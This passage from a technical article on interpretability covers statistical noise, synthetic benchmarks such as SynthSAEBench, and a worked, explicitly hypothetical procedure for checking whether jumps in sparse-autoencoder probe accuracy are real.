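| 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.763 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.773 | 0.005 | 0.780 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.800 | 0.002 |

On three other SAEs, including one for Llama 3.1 8B and one for GPT-2 small, every standard deviation was 0.006 or less. The increases in average accuracy from one value of k to the next are therefore much larger than the noise.

Chanin also calculated that two SAEs, with one run each, must score 3.93 standard deviations apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (at the usual 95% level). With five datasets, this threshold is 0.035 at k = 1 and 0.012 at k = 5. With 113 tasks, it is 0.004 at k = 1 and 0.008 at k = 5. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold, but by less than the paper states. The paper gives 1.6 standard deviations for three runs per SAE, but its formula gives about 2.3.

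These thresholds are not the right ones for the 0.03 rule, although a gain of 0.03 would exceed most of them. The rule applies to F1 on a single letter, while the thresholds are for accuracy averaged over many tasks, and averaging removes most of the noise. If the errors on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation for one task is √5 or √113 times that of the average, or roughly 0.01 to 0.02 in most rows of the table. A rise of 0.03 on one task in one run could therefore be largely noise, although some of the noise cancels when both probes use the same test texts.

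The noise in a measured F1 gain depends mostly on the number of positives in the test set. Suppose a letter begins only 20 test tokens, and the first latent finds 16 of them with perfect precision. If the second latent finds one more, F1 rises from 0.889 to 0.919, which is just enough to count as a split. With 400 such tokens, a true gain of 0.03 would have a standard error of about 0.006, and a measured gain of 0.08, like the one for L, would be far outside the noise.

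### Whether the scores separate better SAEs from worse ones

Chanin trained four SAEs that differed greatly in design and L0, and scored each repeatedly during training. On the 113 tasks, the spread between SAEs was five to seven times as large as the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. On the five datasets, it was about four times the fluctuation at k = 1 and three times at k = 10. For reconstruction error, it was 14 times the fluctuation.

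Similar SAEs were much harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. On the 113 tasks, the choice of variant explained 27% of the variance in scores at k = 1 and 25% at k = 5, more than chance would plausibly produce. At k = 2, 10 and 16 it explained only 14% to 17%. On the five datasets at k = 1, the variant explained 5% and the random starting point 71%.

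This affects the shape of a curve as well as rankings. If one training run happens to produce a good latent for a concept and another does not, the second SAE's curve starts lower and has more room to rise.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE among its latents, and probe accuracy on a reduced set of datasets fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. The probe uses only the latents' activations, so an accuracy curve is not evidence that their decoder directions are correct.

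### Data with known features

In a real model nobody has a list of the true features to check the latents against. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generated artificial activations from 16,384 features of their own, each with a direction in 768 dimensions. Each activation vector comes from four steps:

1. Choose which features are active. The most common is active 40% of the time and the rarest 0.05%, with some tendency for features to occur together. About 34 are active at once.
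2. Apply a hierarchy. Two thirds of the features form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature. A child's strength scales with its parent's.
4. Multiply each direction by its feature's strength, and add them all to a constant vector.

The SAEs have 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than there are features, and train only on the finished vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each SAE in two ways. They pair latents with features one to one and average the cosine similarity between their directions. They also treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it and calculate F1.

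The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while dense probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Thresholds may explain part of this gap, because the researchers tuned one for each dense probe but counted a latent as firing whenever its activation was above zero. Even so, the best latent for a concept is usually imperfect, although every concept in this data is a single direction. Adding latents could therefore improve a probe even though the concept has no parts.

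Matryoshka SAEs detected features best, as measured by F1, and best matched the true directions, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations well but did poorly on the other two measures. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one whose direction best fits what remains of the activation and subtracting its contribution.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions. Fewer dimensions force the features' directions to overlap more. As overlap increased, the other designs reconstructed less accurately, while the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed more accurately but detected features less well. This is probably because, with more overlap, the remainder resembles some latent's direction by accident. Choosing that latent lowers the reconstruction error but gives a probe a false positive.

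SynthSAEBench scores one latent per feature, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with the number of latents, k. Chanin later used the same artificial data to test probes with several latents. In each of the 92 tasks, the probe predicts whether a given feature, or a combination such as "A and B" or "A or B", is active. Chanin ranked 35 trained SAEs by probe accuracy and by how closely they matched the true directions. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

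| Task | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

For single features, accuracy at k = 16 was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so it could no longer distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. Combinations of features need more latents, and for them the larger probe was more informative. A benchmark that uses one value of k for every concept will therefore test some concepts poorly.

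These correlations compare SAEs with one another, so they do not show whether a known combination produces a sudden gain. Showing that would require a separate curve for each task. The artificial data also has no features that need several dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real models may differ from it in ways nobody has thought of.

### Checking an imagined gain between k = 8 and k = 16

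Suppose a probe for recipes has an AUC of 0.70, 0.72, 0.73, 0.75 and 0.87 at k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The last rise, of 0.12, is several times larger than the others. These values and the results of the checks below are hypothetical.

The first check is to repeat the measurement on 20 new splits of the data, ranking the latents again on each training set. With a test set of 50 recipes and 50 other texts, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, so luck could account for much of the rise. With 1,945 texts, the average test set size in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, the standard error is about 0.01. If the rise stays between 0.09 and 0.14 on all 20 splits, luck in drawing the texts is no longer a plausible explanation, but a flaw that affects the whole dataset could still explain the rise, because every split contains it.

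The next check shuffles the labels among the texts and repeats everything, including the ranking. AUC should stay near 0.5 at every k. If it climbs, the procedure has a leak, such as test texts used in the ranking. If it stays near 0.5, a leak is unlikely, but this is a weak test of the gain because the real probe was already well above chance at k = 8. A stricter version keeps the true labels and the first eight latents, and shuffles only the activations of the eight new latents among the texts. If the rise disappears, it did not come just from giving the probe eight more weights to fit, though the probe could still be detecting something that accompanies recipes rather than recipes themselves.

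The next step is to fit a probe at every k from 8 to 16. If each added latent raises AUC by 0.015, the gain looked sudden only because k was doubled. If AUC instead rises slowly to 0.76 at k = 10, jumps to 0.86 at k = 11 and ends at 0.87, one latent accounts for most of the rise, but the rise may look sudden because of where that latent falls in the ranking.

Adding the latents in a different order tests that. Suppose the eleventh latent has an AUC of 0.60 alone and adds 0.10 whether it enters the probe second, sixth or eleventh. It fires on a fifth of the recipes, those for drinks, but so weakly that mean-difference selection ranked it behind latents that fire on fewer texts. If it enters second, AUC jumps to 0.80 at k = 2 and the rest of the curve is smooth. The ranking determined where the jump occurred, but not how much the latent contributed. If the latent had an AUC of 0.5 alone and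 helped only when combined with one particular other latent, it would more likely be cancelling noise, as in the constructed example.

The next step is to exclude that latent and select 16 others for the probe. If AUC is still 0.86, other latents carry the same information. If it drops to 0.77, none of the 16 can replace the excluded latent, though a lower-ranked one might still duplicate it. This test shows whether the probe needs the latent, but finding out whether the model uses it takes an ablation test like the one for first letters.

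The check that takes the most compute is retraining the SAE from different random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of latents were shared between runs for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and matched latents across them if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

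The drinks latent might therefore have no counterpart in a second SAE, even if that SAE captures the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs cover much the same subspace, so another SAE may divide the same directions differently. Comparing whole curves is better than searching for the same latent.

Suppose that in three of five new SAEs one latent adds about 0.10 to the AUC, while in the other two the AUC climbs gradually to 0.87. The activations then contain the information about drinks, but whether the AUC jumps depends on the training run. A jump in all five would rule out an accident of one run, but not a bias that all five share, such as the tendency toward absorption.

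Detecting a flaw in the dataset requires different test data. If all the drinks recipes came from one website, the latent might respond to the site's layout. Barin-Pacela and colleagues built their artificial data to expose this kind of shortcut. The feature to be detected occurs with only one half of the other features in training, and with only the other half in testing. They report results for the best single latent and for all latents together, but not for numbers in between. A similar test set for recipes would contain drinks recipes from other sites and different kinds of text from the original site. If the eleventh latent still adds about 0.10 on this test set, the layout is not the explanation.

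Even if a gain passes every check, we can't tell whether the model has separate features for food and drink or one recipe feature that the SAEs split. The co-activation check would not distinguish these cases, because both look like a union.

### Which checks the published curves have had

| Check | Published results |
|---|---|
| New data splits | Averages over five datasets and over 113 tasks (Chanin) |
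| Shuffled labels | No direct test among the studies discussed here |
| Every k in a range | First letters, k = 1 to 15; neurons, k = 1 to 8, averaged over features |
| Different orders | First letters, neurons and harmful requests; three of the 113 tasks |
| Removing a latent | First letters, by ablation in the model |
| Retrained SAEs | Averages over tasks, with three training runs (Chanin; Choi and colleagues) |
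| Different test data | Harmful requests; eight of the 113 tasks |

The first-letter curves come closest to passing the whole procedure, but the ablation test was run on latents that absorb a letter, not on the pair that produced the jump for L. The table's results from repeated splits and retrained SAEs are for averages rather than the curves of individual concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to a shuffled-label test when they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. When half are flipped, the labels carry no information. But they ran this experiment only at k = 16 and k = 128, so it provides no baseline for the sharp increases in their 113 curves. Running probes at every k around each increase, with new splits and with shuffled labels, would provide that baseline without training another SAE.
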